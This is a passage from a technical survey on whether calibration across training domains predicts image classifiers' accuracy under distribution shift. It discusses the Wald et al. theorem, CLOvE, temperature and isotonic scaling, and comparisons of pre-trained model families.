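The network's own log-odds are $s$, so it is calibrated in domain $i$ only if $2m_i/v_i=1$. With a weight of 2 on the stable feature and 0 on the other, the ratio is 1 in both domains. With a weight of 2 on both features, it is 1.25 in A and 0.75 in B. When this second network gives a probability of 0.9, 94% of the inputs are positive in A and 84% in B. Scaling both weights together changes both ratios by the same factor, so it can't make the network calibrated in both domains.

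The second network is right 96.1% of the time in A and 85.6% in B, compared with 84.1% in both for the network that ignores the unstable feature. Selecting by source accuracy would therefore pick the second network. But in a new domain where the unstable feature has mean $-y$, its accuracy drops to 50%, while the other network stays at 84.1%. Selecting by calibration in each domain would pick the better network.

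Checking calibration on two domains does not always reveal that a network relies on an unstable feature. If the unstable feature has a variance of 3 in A, a network with weights 2 and 1 is perfectly calibrated in both A and B, because the larger variance in A offsets the larger mean. This network is also more accurate than the stable network in both domains, with 90.7% in A and 86.8% in B, but its accuracy is only 67.3% in the new domain. A third training domain, with mean $y$ and variance 1, would show that it is miscalibrated, since the ratio there is 1.2 instead of 1.

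Wald and colleagues prove a general version. They thank Alexandre Ramé for pointing out an error in their original manuscript but don't identify it. The corrected theorem makes these assumptions:

- The probability of a positive label is the same in every domain.
- Given the label, the stable features follow the same normal distribution $\mathcal N(y\mu_s,\Sigma_s)$ in every domain.
- Given the label, the $d$ unstable features follow $\mathcal N(y\mu_i,\Sigma_i)$ in domain $i$, independently of the stable ones.
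- The classifier applies an invertible function to a weighted sum of the features plus a constant.
- There are $k>2d$ training domains in general position, meaning that for every non-zero vector $x$ the $k$ vectors $(\Sigma_i x+\mu_i,\,1)$ span all $d+1$ dimensions.

Under these assumptions, a classifier calibrated in all $k$ domains gives zero weight to every unstable feature. It is therefore also calibrated in every other domain of the same kind, however much the unstable features shift. The general-position condition requires varied domains, but it is mild in the sense that the sets of more than $2d$ domains that violate it have measure zero.

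The proof extends the argument in the example. Let $a$ be the weights on the stable features and $u$ those on the unstable ones. With the logistic function and balanced labels, calibration in domain $i$ requires $v_i=2m_i$, which rearranges to

$$u^\top(\Sigma_i u-2\mu_i)=2a^\top\mu_s-a^\top\Sigma_s a.$$

The right-hand side is the same for every domain. If $u$ is not zero, all the vectors $(\Sigma_i u-2\mu_i,\,1)$ are perpendicular to one fixed non-zero vector, so they cannot span $d+1$ dimensions. General position requires that they do, so $u$ must be zero.

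### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out reliance on unstable features, but it does not guarantee accuracy. A classifier that always outputs the overall frequency of positive labels is calibrated in every domain, and so is one that uses only the weakest stable feature with the right weight. Wald and colleagues therefore recommend combining calibration with some guarantee of accuracy. They also prove a result for regression in which some features cause the outcome and the distribution of those features changes between domains. In that setting, calibration of both the mean and the variance in enough domains determines all the weights, so a constant predictor cannot be calibrated in all of them. That result also assumes linear relations and normal distributions.

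Ignoring an unstable feature can lower accuracy on a particular target. If the unstable feature in the example had a mean of $2y$ in the new domain, the network that uses both features would be right 98.3% of the time, while the stable network would still be right only 84.1%. The theorem protects against targets where the feature's relation to the label weakens or reverses, which a user may not face.

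The number of domains is a severe limit in practice, since a deep network's last layer has hundreds of features or more. In the paper's split, Camelyon17 has four training hospitals, which is enough for one unstable feature. If the unstable features are uncorrelated and have equal variances within each domain, $d+2$ domains suffice for $d$ unstable features, so four hospitals would cover two.

Deep networks can also satisfy the condition by learning a separate rule for each domain, which the linear classifier cannot do. Tissue stains often reveal which hospital a slide came from, so a flexible network could recognize the hospital and use whatever unstable features help there. If it learned the true probability of a tumour given everything in the image, it would be calibrated in every training hospital while relying fully on those features. In a new hospital, none of its rules might work.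 The theorem therefore depends on the classifier being linear. Wald and colleagues describe the theory as motivation for their methods and not as a full justification, since it covers only linear models and unlimited data.

### Training for calibration in every domain

They tested the idea with a penalty called CLOvE (Calibration Loss Over Environments). For $n$ examples from one domain, let $r_j$ be the network's confidence on example $j$, and let $c_j$ be 1 if its answer is right and 0 if not. The penalty for that domain is

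$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{j,l}(c_j-r_j)(c_l-r_l)\,e^{-2.5(r_j-r_l)^2}.$$

The exponential gives more weight to pairs of examples with similar confidence. If the network is overconfident throughout a range of confidence, the products for pairs in that range are positive on average and the penalty grows. Training minimizes the ordinary loss plus a multiple of the penalties summed over domains. The ordinary loss is needed because a constant predictor can also bring the penalty to zero.

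Another method takes less computation. It corrects the network's scores without changing the network, using isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing function. The "naive" version fits the function to validation data pooled from all domains. The "robust" version minimizes the squared error in the domain where that error is largest. Unlike temperature scaling, both versions can change the predicted labels. For example, raising a score from 0.4 to 0.6 can change the label from "healthy" to "tumour".

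The table gives target accuracy in percent for networks first trained with ERM, averaged over four runs. CivilComments is a WILDS dataset for detecting toxic online comments, and its domains are the demographic groups the comments mention.

| Dataset and score | Original | Naive isotonic | Robust isotonic | CLOvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW, worst region | 32.63 | 33.09 | 37.19 | 44.16 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 66.66 | 71.23 | 71.22 | 75.75 |
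| CivilComments, average over groups | 63.65 | 76.98 | 78.99 | 80.39 |

CLOvE also helped networks first trained with other algorithms. On FMoW, it added 8.3 points to networks trained with DeepCORAL and 10.9 to those trained with invariant risk minimization (IRM), which penalizes features whose best linear classifier differs between domains. On Camelyon17, the gains were 7.5 points for DeepCORAL and 3.1 for IRM. For CivilComments, Wald and colleagues state an average improvement of 21.5%, but the CLOvE gains in their table average 17.7 points over three training algorithms.

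These gains are large, but they don't isolate the effect of calibration in each domain. CLOvE replaces the top of the trained network with three new hidden layers and trains them on validation data from several domains, and the comparison has no control that trains the same layers in the same way without the penalty. On Camelyon17, naive and robust isotonic regression gave practically the same result, so accounting for separate hospitals made almost no difference to the post-processing. Isotonic regression preserves the order of the scores apart from creating ties, so the improvement probably came from moving the cut-off between the two labels. Results on Camelyon17 also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 14.4 points for the original ERM networks. The clearest evidence that accounting for separate domains helps is on FMoW, where the robust version beat the naive one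 by 4.1 points.

### Choosing among networks

Wald and colleagues used calibration to choose among networks trained on Colored MNIST. In this dataset, whether a handwritten digit is below 5 correctly predicts the label 75% of the time. The digit's colour correctly predicts the label 90% of the time in one training domain, 80% in the other and 10% in the target domain. A network that ignores colour can therefore reach 75% accuracy in every domain, while one that uses only colour gets about 85% on the training domains and 10% on the target.

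One study trained 100 networks with each of three methods: ERM, IRM and CLOvE. Its selection rule corrects each network's scores with isotonic regression or a similar method, then adds up the network's expected calibration error (ECE) over the training domains. Among networks above a chosen source accuracy, the rule picks the one with the lowest total. The network with the highest source accuracy had 85.43% accuracy on the source data and 10.96% on the target. With the source accuracy threshold set below 75%, the calibration rule picked a network with 64.98% accuracy on the target.

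Average ECE across the training domains had a Pearson correlation of −0.92 with target accuracy, compared with −0.59 for the IRM penalty. The relation held within each training method, so it is not just a result of pooling ordinary networks with networks trained to be stable.

Calibration worked here as a selection signal, on a dataset designed to make source accuracy fail. The threshold matters a lot, because target accuracy fell sharply when the rule required more than 75% accuracy on source data. Someone with an ordinary dataset would not know where that drop occurs. Wald and colleagues also plotted target accuracy against average ECE for their Camelyon17 networks and found that better-calibrated networks had higher accuracy. The plot mixes original and corrected networks and does not show what ECE adds to source accuracy as a predictor.

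Work from 2025 and 2026 gives some reason to expect smaller benefits on datasets other than Colored MNIST. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues found that on most of the leading datasets they audited, unlike on Colored MNIST, models with higher source accuracy still tend to have higher target accuracy. Liu and colleagues tested a similar rule in 2026 and found no clear gain in target accuracy. But their rule scored calibration class by class and compared checkpoints within a training run, so the result tests the theorem about separate domains only indirectly.

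### Opposite signs on DomainNet and OfficeHome

Wenzel and colleagues tested the broader claim that calibration across domains indicates target accuracy. They averaged each network's ECE and error over the labelled domains that were neither source nor target. Networks with lower ECE on these held-out domains tended to make fewer mistakes on the target in OfficeHome, but more in DomainNet.

Held-out ECE did predict target ECE, and it was a better predictor than ECE on source data or on corrupted source images. Wenzel and colleagues similarly found that demographic disparity on source data was informative about target calibration but not about target accuracy. Both results fit the part of the theorem about calibration carrying over to new domains, but they do not support the further step from calibration to accuracy.

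A shortage of domains does not seem to be the main reason for the mixed signs. The theorem needs more than two domains per unstable feature, so more domains should help. But DomainNet, which provides four held-out domains for each pair of source and target, did not give a more favourable result than OfficeHome, which provides only two.

The shifts may fall outside the theorem because moving from photographs to sketches changes almost everything about an image, so there may be few features whose distribution, given the label, stays the same. DomainNet is also much harder than OfficeHome. DeiT, one of the best architectures in the study, had a mean target error of 70% on DomainNet and 34% on OfficeHome. As with FMoW, the negative sign could arise because longer training made networks more accurate but also more overconfident, though Wenzel and colleagues did not test this.

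ECE is also a crude measure of whether a network meets the theorem's condition. Wenzel and colleagues appear to have used each network's raw confidence, whereas the selection rule on Colored MNIST corrects the scores first. Wald and colleagues call that correction crucial, because a badly miscalibrated network may need only a simple adjustment. A network that is equally overconfident in every domain has a high raw ECE even though its scores mean the same thing everywhere. A network can also have an ECE of zero without meeting the condition. Suppose that in one domain 95% of inputs with a score of 0.9 are positive, and so are 15% of inputs with a score of 0.1. The network's answers are then right 95% and 85% of the time. If the two groups are the same size, it is right 90% of the time at a confidence of 0.9, so its ECE is zero. But the theorem requires each score to match the frequency of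 positive labels, and neither does.

Gong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift*, show how much of the raw ECE on these two datasets temperature scaling can remove. They trained ResNet-18 classifiers and fitted the temperature on either source data or labelled data from two or three additional domains, none of them the target. The table shows mean target ECE in percent.

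| Data used to choose the temperature | OfficeHome | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.66 | 16.99 |
| Source domain(s) | 10.45 | 16.93 |
| Several other domains, pooled | 6.80 | 7.83 |
| Target domain (needs target labels) | 3.94 | 2.00 |

On DomainNet, scaling with a single temperature chosen on other domains cut target ECE by more than half without changing any predicted label. Differences in raw ECE between networks could therefore largely reflect how inflated their confidences are. Choosing the temperature on source data alone did not help on DomainNet and made calibration worse on OfficeHome.

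Calibrating on several domains can still worsen calibration on a target that is unlike them. For a network trained on OfficeHome's product shots, a temperature chosen on art and clip art raised ECE on real photographs from 4.59% to 10.83%. Gong and colleagues attribute such failures to too little overlap between the target and the domains used for calibration.

### Repairing calibration after training

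A single temperature is also a compromise between domains that need different ones. Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, avoid this by giving each input its own temperature. They choose a temperature for each calibration domain and then fit a linear regression that predicts it from the network's internal features. The regression then predicts a temperature for each new image, so the method doesn't require the image's domain label.

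Like a single temperature, the method leaves the predicted labels, and therefore the accuracy, unchanged. But it can change which answers get the highest confidence, because two inputs with the same original confidence may receive different temperatures.

On RxRx1, mean ECE over 14 target domains fell from 26.22% for an unscaled ResNet-50 to 13.78% with one temperature and 5.25% with the new method. The calibration data came from only four other domains. On GLDv2, a set of landmark photographs, ECE fell less, from 11.36% unscaled to 10.75% with one temperature and 9.76% with the new method. Yu and colleagues support the method with a bound on how far its confidences on the target can be from the best available ones. The bound is small only when the target resembles some mixture of the calibration domains, and it doesn't concern accuracy.

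Their results also show what happens when ECE is used to rank models. The next table gives mean ECE, in percent, on the calibration domains of ImageNet-C (corrupted ImageNet images), measured on images not used to fit the temperatures.

| Network | Before scaling | Rank | After multi-domain scaling | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 4.77 | 1 | 3.76 | 1 |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 6.78 | 2 | 3.99 | 4 |
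| BiT-M-R50 | 6.93 | 3 | 3.86 | 3 |
| ResNet-50 | 7.36 | 4 | 3.84 | 2 |

The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is only 0.2, although every network gives the same answers before and after the repair. The gap between the best and worst ECE shrinks from 2.59 points to 0.23. The three-network example showed the same problem, but these networks are real and their calibration is measured separately in each domain. If developers repair their networks this way, low ECE on several domains no longer shows which networks ignore unstable features, because the repair doesn't remove a network's reliance on them.

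Better-calibrated confidences help estimate a network's accuracy on a new domain from unlabelled images. Yu and colleagues compared mean confidence with actual accuracy on each target domain. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, the average gap between the two fell from 5.15 points without scaling to 1.70 with their method. On RxRx1 it fell from 26.20 to 4.76, but on GLDv2 only from 9.72 to 8.08. A user could rank networks by these estimates when the networks' accuracies differ by clearly more than such gaps. Yu and colleagues did not try this, and it would require images from the target domain.

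## Comparisons of published pre-trained models

Most people who need an image classifier download a pre-trained network and use it directly or fine-tune it. The networks they choose between differ in architecture, size and pre-training data, so they vary much more than training runs of one recipe do. Among these networks, those that are more accurate on a target are often also better calibrated there. This mostly answers question (c), whether target calibration and target accuracy go together, so it need not contradict Wenzel and colleagues, who found that ECE transferred poorly from source to target. Choosing a network without target labels still requires an answer to question (a), whether source calibration predicts target accuracy.

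### Model families on ImageNet

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compares families of image classifiers, where a family is one architecture and training method in several sizes. The released measurements cover 180 models from 16 families, but the paper concentrates on 28 models from eight. ViT (a transformer), MLP-Mixer (which has simpler layers) and BiT (large ResNets) were trained on large labelled datasets. ResNeXt-WSL was trained on social media images with hashtags as labels, and SimCLR on images without labels. The other three families are CLIP, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent and AlexNet, which dates from 2012.

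Every model family except CLIP finished its training on ImageNet, so ImageNet was the source dataset. The target datasets were ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-C (15 kinds of corruption at five strengths) and ImageNet-A, which contains photographs selected because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them.

ViT, MLP-Mixer and BiT were both accurate and well calibrated on ImageNet, and the differences between families largely persisted on the targets. Minderer and colleagues call a model Pareto-optimal if no other model is both more accurate and better calibrated. The models that were Pareto-optimal on ImageNet remained so on the natural shifts. Minderer and colleagues take this as a hopeful answer to question (b), whether source calibration predicts target calibration. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the most accurate model is always Pareto-optimal, however badly calibrated. The same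 models can stay Pareto-optimal partly because those that are accurate on ImageNet tend to be accurate on the shifted data too.

Their answer to question (c) is a clear yes. On target data, ECE rose with error in every family, and a power law, $\mathrm{ECE}=a\cdot\text{error}^k$, fitted some families well. However, the analysis pools easy and hard targets, which can create a correlation even when there is none on any single target. Pooling probably doesn't fully explain the result, because accurate models also tend to be better calibrated in separate plots for the natural shifts.

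### Larger models are more accurate but have higher source ECE

Within most families, the larger models were more accurate on ImageNet but slightly worse calibrated. Longer pre-training had a similar effect on BiT.

| Model | Source error | Source ECE |
|---|---|---|
| ViT, smaller | 0.194 | 0.010 |
| ViT, larger | 0.118 | 0.017 |
| BiT-R101x3, shorter pre-training | 0.232 | 0.019 |
| BiT-R101x3, longer pre-training | 0.176 | 0.028 |

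On strongly corrupted images, the larger models of most families were better on both measures. For question (a), choosing the model with the lowest source ECE is misleading within these families, because it tends to favor small models, which are less accurate on both the source and the target. The exception was ResNeXt-WSL, whose larger models had lower source error and lower source ECE.

The correlation in a mixed pool therefore depends on which models are in it. If the pool has one model from each of several families, the models with low source ECE might well be those from the strong families, but if it has many sizes of one family, they would tend to be the weak members.

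Minderer and colleagues also asked which model a user should prefer when one is more accurate and the other is better calibrated. They assumed that the user could pay a fixed cost to have a person check an answer whenever the network's confidence was low. For two BiT models, one with an error rate 0.08 lower and the other with an ECE 0.009 lower, the more accurate model cost less even when up to 70% of cases went to a person. A ResNeXt-WSL that was more accurate than a ViT by 0.03 also cost less in most settings, although the ViT's ECE was 0.03 lower.

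### Temperature scaling and the number of bins

Before temperature scaling, MLP-Mixer, ViT and BiT overlapped on a plot of in-distribution expected calibration error (ECE) against in-distribution classification error. Minderer and colleagues then fitted a temperature for each model on 10,000 ImageNet images and measured ECE on the other 40,000. After scaling, the families separated. At a given accuracy, ViT was better calibrated than BiT, while SimCLR and ResNeXt-WSL were worse calibrated than BiT.

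Scaling also removed a misleading result for EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, whose raw ECE fell as the corruption grew stronger. The network was underconfident on ordinary images, and networks generally become more overconfident as images get harder, which cancelled part of its underconfidence. After scaling on ImageNet, its ECE rose with corruption, as in the other families.

The probable cause is label smoothing, which trains a network towards softened probabilities instead of 0 and 1. Minderer and colleagues trained EfficientNet-B4 networks with different amounts of it. Before scaling, the amount that gave the lowest ECE depended on corruption strength. After scaling, the network trained without it had the lowest ECE at every strength. Raw ECE therefore partly reflects whether a network's overall confidence happens to suit the difficulty of the test images.

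Even after scaling, the way ECE is estimated can determine the result. Among BiT models, source ECE was almost a linear function of source error, but the slope was positive or negative depending on the number of bins. Each bin holds a limited number of images, so its accuracy differs from its confidence by chance even when the network is perfectly calibrated. For the squared version of ECE, this adds on average

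$$\frac{1}{n_i}\,\mathrm{Var}(A-C)$$

to the squared gap in bin $i$, where $n_i$ is the number of images, $A$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $C$ is the confidence.

With 40,000 images and 100 equally full bins, each bin holds 400. If a perfectly calibrated network is right on half the images in a bin, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.020 between confidence and accuracy. If it is right on 95% of them, the average gap is about 0.009. Less accurate networks have more bins with accuracy near 50%, so using many bins raises their measured ECE more. The two ViTs in the table differ by only 0.007, so an artefact of this size matters. Minderer and colleagues found that their conclusions about model families still held with other versions of ECE and with NLL.

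### One hundred models fine-tuned on five datasets

Users with their own labels usually fine-tune a published network before using it. Naganuma and colleagues fine-tuned 100 published networks of between 3 million and about 600 million parameters. They held out one domain of each dataset as the target, trained on the others, and chose the learning rate and other settings by accuracy on those source domains. Target error and target ECE both fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Larger pre-training datasets also lowered both.

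These results answer question (c) but not (a) or (b), because Naganuma and colleagues report ECE only on the target. Naganuma and colleagues suggest that better calibration partly explains the higher accuracy, citing Wald and colleagues' theorem about calibration in several domains. But low ECE in a single target domain doesn't meet that theorem's condition, and the trend could arise just as easily if larger networks were both more accurate and better calibrated.

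The choice of pre-trained network made a large difference to target accuracy. On OfficeHome, the best network reached 87.4%, compared with 64.7% for a ResNet-50 trained with the best specialized algorithm. But network size predicted target accuracy less reliably than source accuracy did. Naganuma and colleagues list source and target accuracy, averaged over three random seeds, for three ResNets, two ConvNeXts (recent convolutional networks) and two ViTs. The following Spearman correlations with target accuracy are calculated from those figures.

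| Dataset | Number of parameters | Source accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| OfficeHome | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| DomainNet | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| VLCS | 0.39 | 0.96 |

A larger network can have higher target accuracy than a smaller one even when their source accuracies are nearly the same. On PACS, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 have source accuracies of 96.46% and 96.49%, but target accuracies of 82.8% and 89.2%. On VLCS, however, ResNet-152 does no better than ResNet-50, with a target accuracy of 73.7% compared with 73.9%.

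VGG and MLP-Mixer were exceptions to the trend with size. The VGG networks have more than 130 million parameters, yet their ImageNet accuracy is 69% to 72%, lower than that of a ResNet-50 with 26 million. The larger MLP-Mixer has 208 million parameters and reaches 72.1%, while the smaller one has 60 million and reaches 76.6%. Extra parameters had not made these networks better at ImageNet, so it is unsurprising that they did not help on the target.

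EfficientNets were a different kind of exception. They had lower target accuracy than other networks with the same ImageNet accuracy, and fine-tuning left them poorly calibrated on the target. Naganuma and colleagues suspect the automated search that produced the architecture overfitted it to ImageNet.

MLP-Mixer was one of the best families in Minderer and colleagues' study but did poorly in Naganuma and colleagues'. The former used versions pre-trained on at least 300 million images, and the latter used versions pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, which has about 14 million. Pre-training data may not be the only reason for the different results, because the studies also fine-tuned and tested the networks differently. Still, the contrast makes it harder to attribute Mixer's good calibration to its architecture alone, as Minderer and colleagues were inclined to do.

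Naganuma and colleagues repeated their measurements with adaptive calibration error, whose bins each hold the same number of predictions, to check that ECE's fixed bins had not distorted the results. They found almost the same values. Their printed formula averages over all $K$ classes and cannot exceed $2/K$, which is 0.006 on DomainNet, so they probably computed a version that considers only the predicted label.

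### Pre-training recipes that help accuracy but not calibration

Comparing versions of one architecture removes the effect of size. For ResNet-50, Naganuma and colleagues found that pre-training with RandAugment or AugMix improved target accuracy. Pre-training with AutoAugment, AdvProp (which adds adversarial images) or Noisy Student (which adds unlabelled images) also made EfficientNets more accurate on the target. Their target ECE, however, did not always improve. The association in question (c) is therefore less dependable among networks of the same size and architecture.

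Higher ImageNet accuracy did not always bring higher target accuracy either. The original ResNet-50 has an ImageNet accuracy of 76.1%, and newer training recipes raise this to 81.2% (A1) and 80.9% (v2). After fine-tuning, v2 networks consistently had higher target accuracy than the originals, but networks trained with A1 and two related recipes often had lower accuracy. These three recipes did not always improve target ECE either. Because they change many things at once, Naganuma and colleagues can only guess that the loss function or the optimizer was responsible.

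Their results for weight decay, a penalty on large weights during fine-tuning, are unclear. They write that stronger weight decay lowered target accuracy but improved ECE on PACS, OfficeHome and DomainNet, which would be a direct counterexample to (c). But elsewhere in the paper, they say the same ECE results show no clear trends.

### Recent models that are underconfident on ImageNet

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent networks, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, all pre-trained on ImageNet-22k, with three older ones, ResNet-50, a Swin transformer and ViT. The recent networks were more accurate on ImageNet but had higher source ECE because they were underconfident. Selecting for low source ECE would therefore favour the older networks, even though they were less accurate on ImageNet.

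| | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy | 86.2% | 81.8% |
| Source ECE | 0.094 | 0.038 |
| Source ECE after temperature scaling | 0.016 | 0.021 |

Someone choosing by raw source ECE would pick ViT. Miller and colleagues found that source accuracy predicts accuracy on ImageNet-V2 almost perfectly, so ConvNeXt should be several points more accurate there too. ViT would then be the wrong choice, and the answer to question (a) would be no for this pair. Someone choosing by ECE after temperature scaling would pick ConvNeXt.

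The problem extends beyond one pair. If each of the three recent networks has higher accuracy and higher source ECE than each of the older ones, as Hekler and colleagues' description suggests, the Spearman correlation between low ECE and high accuracy is between −0.54 and −1, depending on the order within each group.

From the source data to ImageNet-V2, the recent networks' ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while the older networks' ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051. These ranges don't show whether ConvNeXt or ViT was better calibrated on ImageNet-V2, because they would put ConvNeXt's ECE between 0.057 and 0.072 and ViT's between 0.054 and 0.089.

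The same shift can change two models' ECE in opposite directions. If ConvNeXt is underconfident in every bin, its mean confidence on ImageNet is $0.862-0.094=0.768$. If ViT is overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence is $0.818+0.038=0.856$. Suppose a shift lowers both models' accuracy by 14 points and their mean confidence by 9. ConvNeXt's ECE falls from 0.094 to 0.044, and ViT's rises from 0.038 to 0.088, although both models' confidence has risen by the same five points relative to their accuracy. In this example, the answer to question (b) is that the model with lower source ECE has higher target ECE.

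Temperature scaling can remove the underconfidence that helps keep a recent network calibrated under a severe shift. At the two strongest levels of corruption, scaling on source data raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 and 0.034. Even after such corrections, the recent networks were better calibrated than the older ones under severe shifts. Minderer and colleagues' explanation of EfficientNet-NoisyStudent fits these results, but Hekler and colleagues did not separate the effects of architecture, pre-training data and regularization. The older ViT was also pre-trained on a large dataset, ImageNet-21k, so scale alone does not adequately explain the difference.

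### The same networks on other tasks

Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned four of the architectures on medical images: breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and retinal scans. On source data of all four types, the convolutional networks ResNet and ConvNeXt were more accurate and better calibrated than the transformers ViT and BEiT. On artificially corrupted skin images, ConvNeXt kept the highest accuracy and the lowest ECE. Choosing by source ECE would favour ConvNeXt over ViT, the reverse of the choice on ImageNet. This result is favourable for question (a), but it involves only four networks and one shifted dataset, and choosing by source accuracy would also favour the convolutional networks.

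A larger comparison, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), also found that pre-trained networks can be well calibrated on source data after fine-tuning. It covered 420 models trained on eight tasks, including several kinds of medical image. Models fine-tuned from large pre-trained networks were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch, on both source and shifted data, which supports a yes to question (b) for the choice between these two groups. But among methods for improving calibration, those that gave better calibration under shift often gave worse calibration on the source. The answer to (b) therefore depends on whether the candidates differ in pre-training or in how developers adjusted the models' confidence.

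Pre-trained networks can also have similar calibration on source data but very different calibration on target data. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 networks on satellite and aerial images. They left each network unchanged and, for classification, trained only a linear classifier on its features. On two datasets where all the networks received ordinary colour images, mean source ECE was 0.023 for networks pre-trained on satellite or aerial images and 0.024 for general-purpose ones. Under heavy simulated cloud, the figures were 0.44 and 0.25, so the answer to (b) here is no.

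The two groups also had similar accuracy on clean images, and corruption removed about as much useful information from the satellite networks' features as from the others'. Lower target accuracy alone therefore does not explain the satellite networks' much larger ECE. Rankings on clean images were poor predictors of rankings on images corrupted at the third level of severity. Clean accuracy is therefore a poor guide for choosing among these networks, and clean ECE is no better.

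### CLIP and language models

ImageNet is only loosely source data for CLIP models, since they were not originally trained on it. Minderer and colleagues found CLIP well calibrated for its accuracy, but later comparisons show that this depends on the CLIP model.

Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2023), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, compared CLIP models with networks trained on labelled images, using both ConvNeXt and ViT architectures. The CLIP models were overconfident on ImageNet and ImageNet-R, while the supervised ones were slightly underconfident, which supports Hekler and colleagues' finding that some modern supervised networks are underconfident. The CLIP models had higher ECE but were more accurate on ImageNet-R. This is a counterexample to (c), and a user guided by source ECE would probably have chosen a supervised network and lost accuracy on ImageNet-R.

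The pre-training data seem to explain much of the variation. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024) traces the earlier favourable result mainly to CLIP models trained on WIT, a collection of images and text. Models trained on another collection, LAION-80M, were much worse calibrated than standard networks. Some models trained on different subsets of LAION had similar accuracy but different calibration, so ECE was of little use for predicting accuracy among these models.

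*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) reports the same pattern and adds that CLIP models were better calibrated than other networks after temperature scaling. Both papers say fine-tuning raises accuracy and creates a trade-off with calibration, but the earlier one reports lower calibration error after fine-tuning and the later one reports higher error. Only higher error would be a trade-off, so the earlier wording may be a mistake. When Naganuma and colleagues tested three CLIP models without fine-tuning them, ECE was worse for models with larger image networks, the opposite of their main result.

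There is much less evidence on language models. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) fine-tunes Llama3-8B on ARC-E, a set of easy science questions, and tests it on harder science questions and two other question sets. It compares ways of keeping one model calibrated under shift and finds that its own method works well. It does not show whether, of two different language models, the one better calibrated on familiar questions will be more accurate on unfamiliar ones.

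### Size and pre-training data as common causes

Larger networks and larger pre-training datasets can improve target accuracy and target calibration together without either causing the other. Let $s$ be the logarithm of a network's size, and suppose that

$$\text{target error}=a-bs+u,\qquad \text{target ECE}=c-ds+v,$$

where $b$ and $d$ are positive, and the noise terms $u$ and $v$ are independent of each other and of size. If size accounts for $r$ times as much variance as noise does in each equation, the correlation between target error and target ECE is

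$$\frac{r}{1+r}.$$

In a pool like Naganuma and colleagues', with sizes from 3 million to 600 million parameters, $r$ might be 4, and the correlation would be 0.80. For a user choosing among networks of 60 to 90 million parameters, the range of $s$ is only about 8% as wide. With the same equations and noise, and sizes spread similarly within both ranges, $r$ drops to about 0.023, and so does the correlation. The better-calibrated of two such networks would then be the more accurate one about 51% of the time.

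More pre-training data can improve both accuracy and calibration on the target while leaving source ECE almost unchanged. Minderer and colleagues compared versions of BiT-R50x1 pre-trained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. More data consistently increased accuracy, but source ECE after temperature scaling was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 respectively. In Naganuma and colleagues' networks, more pre-training data lowered both target error and target ECE.

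## Large banks of architectures and the reliability of calibration measures

The number of bins determined whether source ECE rose or fell with source error among the BiT networks that Minderer and colleagues compared. A few dozen published networks can't show how often such choices change a ranking. Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, computed 102 measures, most of them versions of calibration error, for 117,702 trained networks.

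### Thirty-nine thousand designs and three datasets

The networks come from a public collection that Dong, Liu and colleagues (2020) describe in *NATS-Bench*. They built it to compare methods for automatically finding good network designs, known as neural architecture search. The collection has two parts, both made up entirely of convolutional networks.

- The topology part varies a small block that repeats throughout the network. Each of the block's six connections performs one of five operations, such as a convolution, passing its input on unchanged or passing on nothing. That gives $5^6=15{,}625$ designs, of which 6,466 are really different.
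- The size part uses a single block and varies the width of five layers, with eight possible widths from 8 to 64 channels. That gives $8^5=32{,}768$ designs.

The collection has $6{,}466+32{,}768=39{,}234$ distinct designs, each trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet16-120 (images from 120 ImageNet classes, shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels). This makes $3\times39{,}234=117{,}702$ networks, which Tao and colleagues call unique architectures even though each design appears three times.

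Tao and colleagues computed five binned measures with nine bin counts from 5 to 500, before and after temperature scaling, which gives 90 of the 102 measures. The five are ECE, a version whose bins hold equal numbers of samples, two class-wise versions, and the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin. The other 12 include NLL and several calibration measures that need no bins.

They compared rankings with Kendall's correlation, which looks at every pair of networks. If two measures put $C$ pairs in the same order and $D$ pairs in opposite orders, then

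$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}.$$

The share of pairs that the two measures rank in the same order is $(1+\tau)/2$, so a correlation of 0.70 means that they agree on 85% of pairs.

### Calibration on a second dataset

A design with low ECE on one dataset did not reliably have low ECE on another. Across the topology designs, the ECE ranking on CIFAR-10 had little correlation with the ranking on CIFAR-100 and none with that on ImageNet16-120. Among the 1,000 most accurate designs, the correlation between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet16-120 was negative. The rankings on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet16-120 were somewhat more correlated. Tao and colleagues found similarly weak agreement between ImageNet16-120 and the two CIFAR datasets for 11 vision transformers that they fine-tuned on each dataset.

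The weak correlation for the two CIFAR datasets is less surprising than they suggest. They write that it is notable because the images are the same, but the two datasets contain different photographs of different classes.

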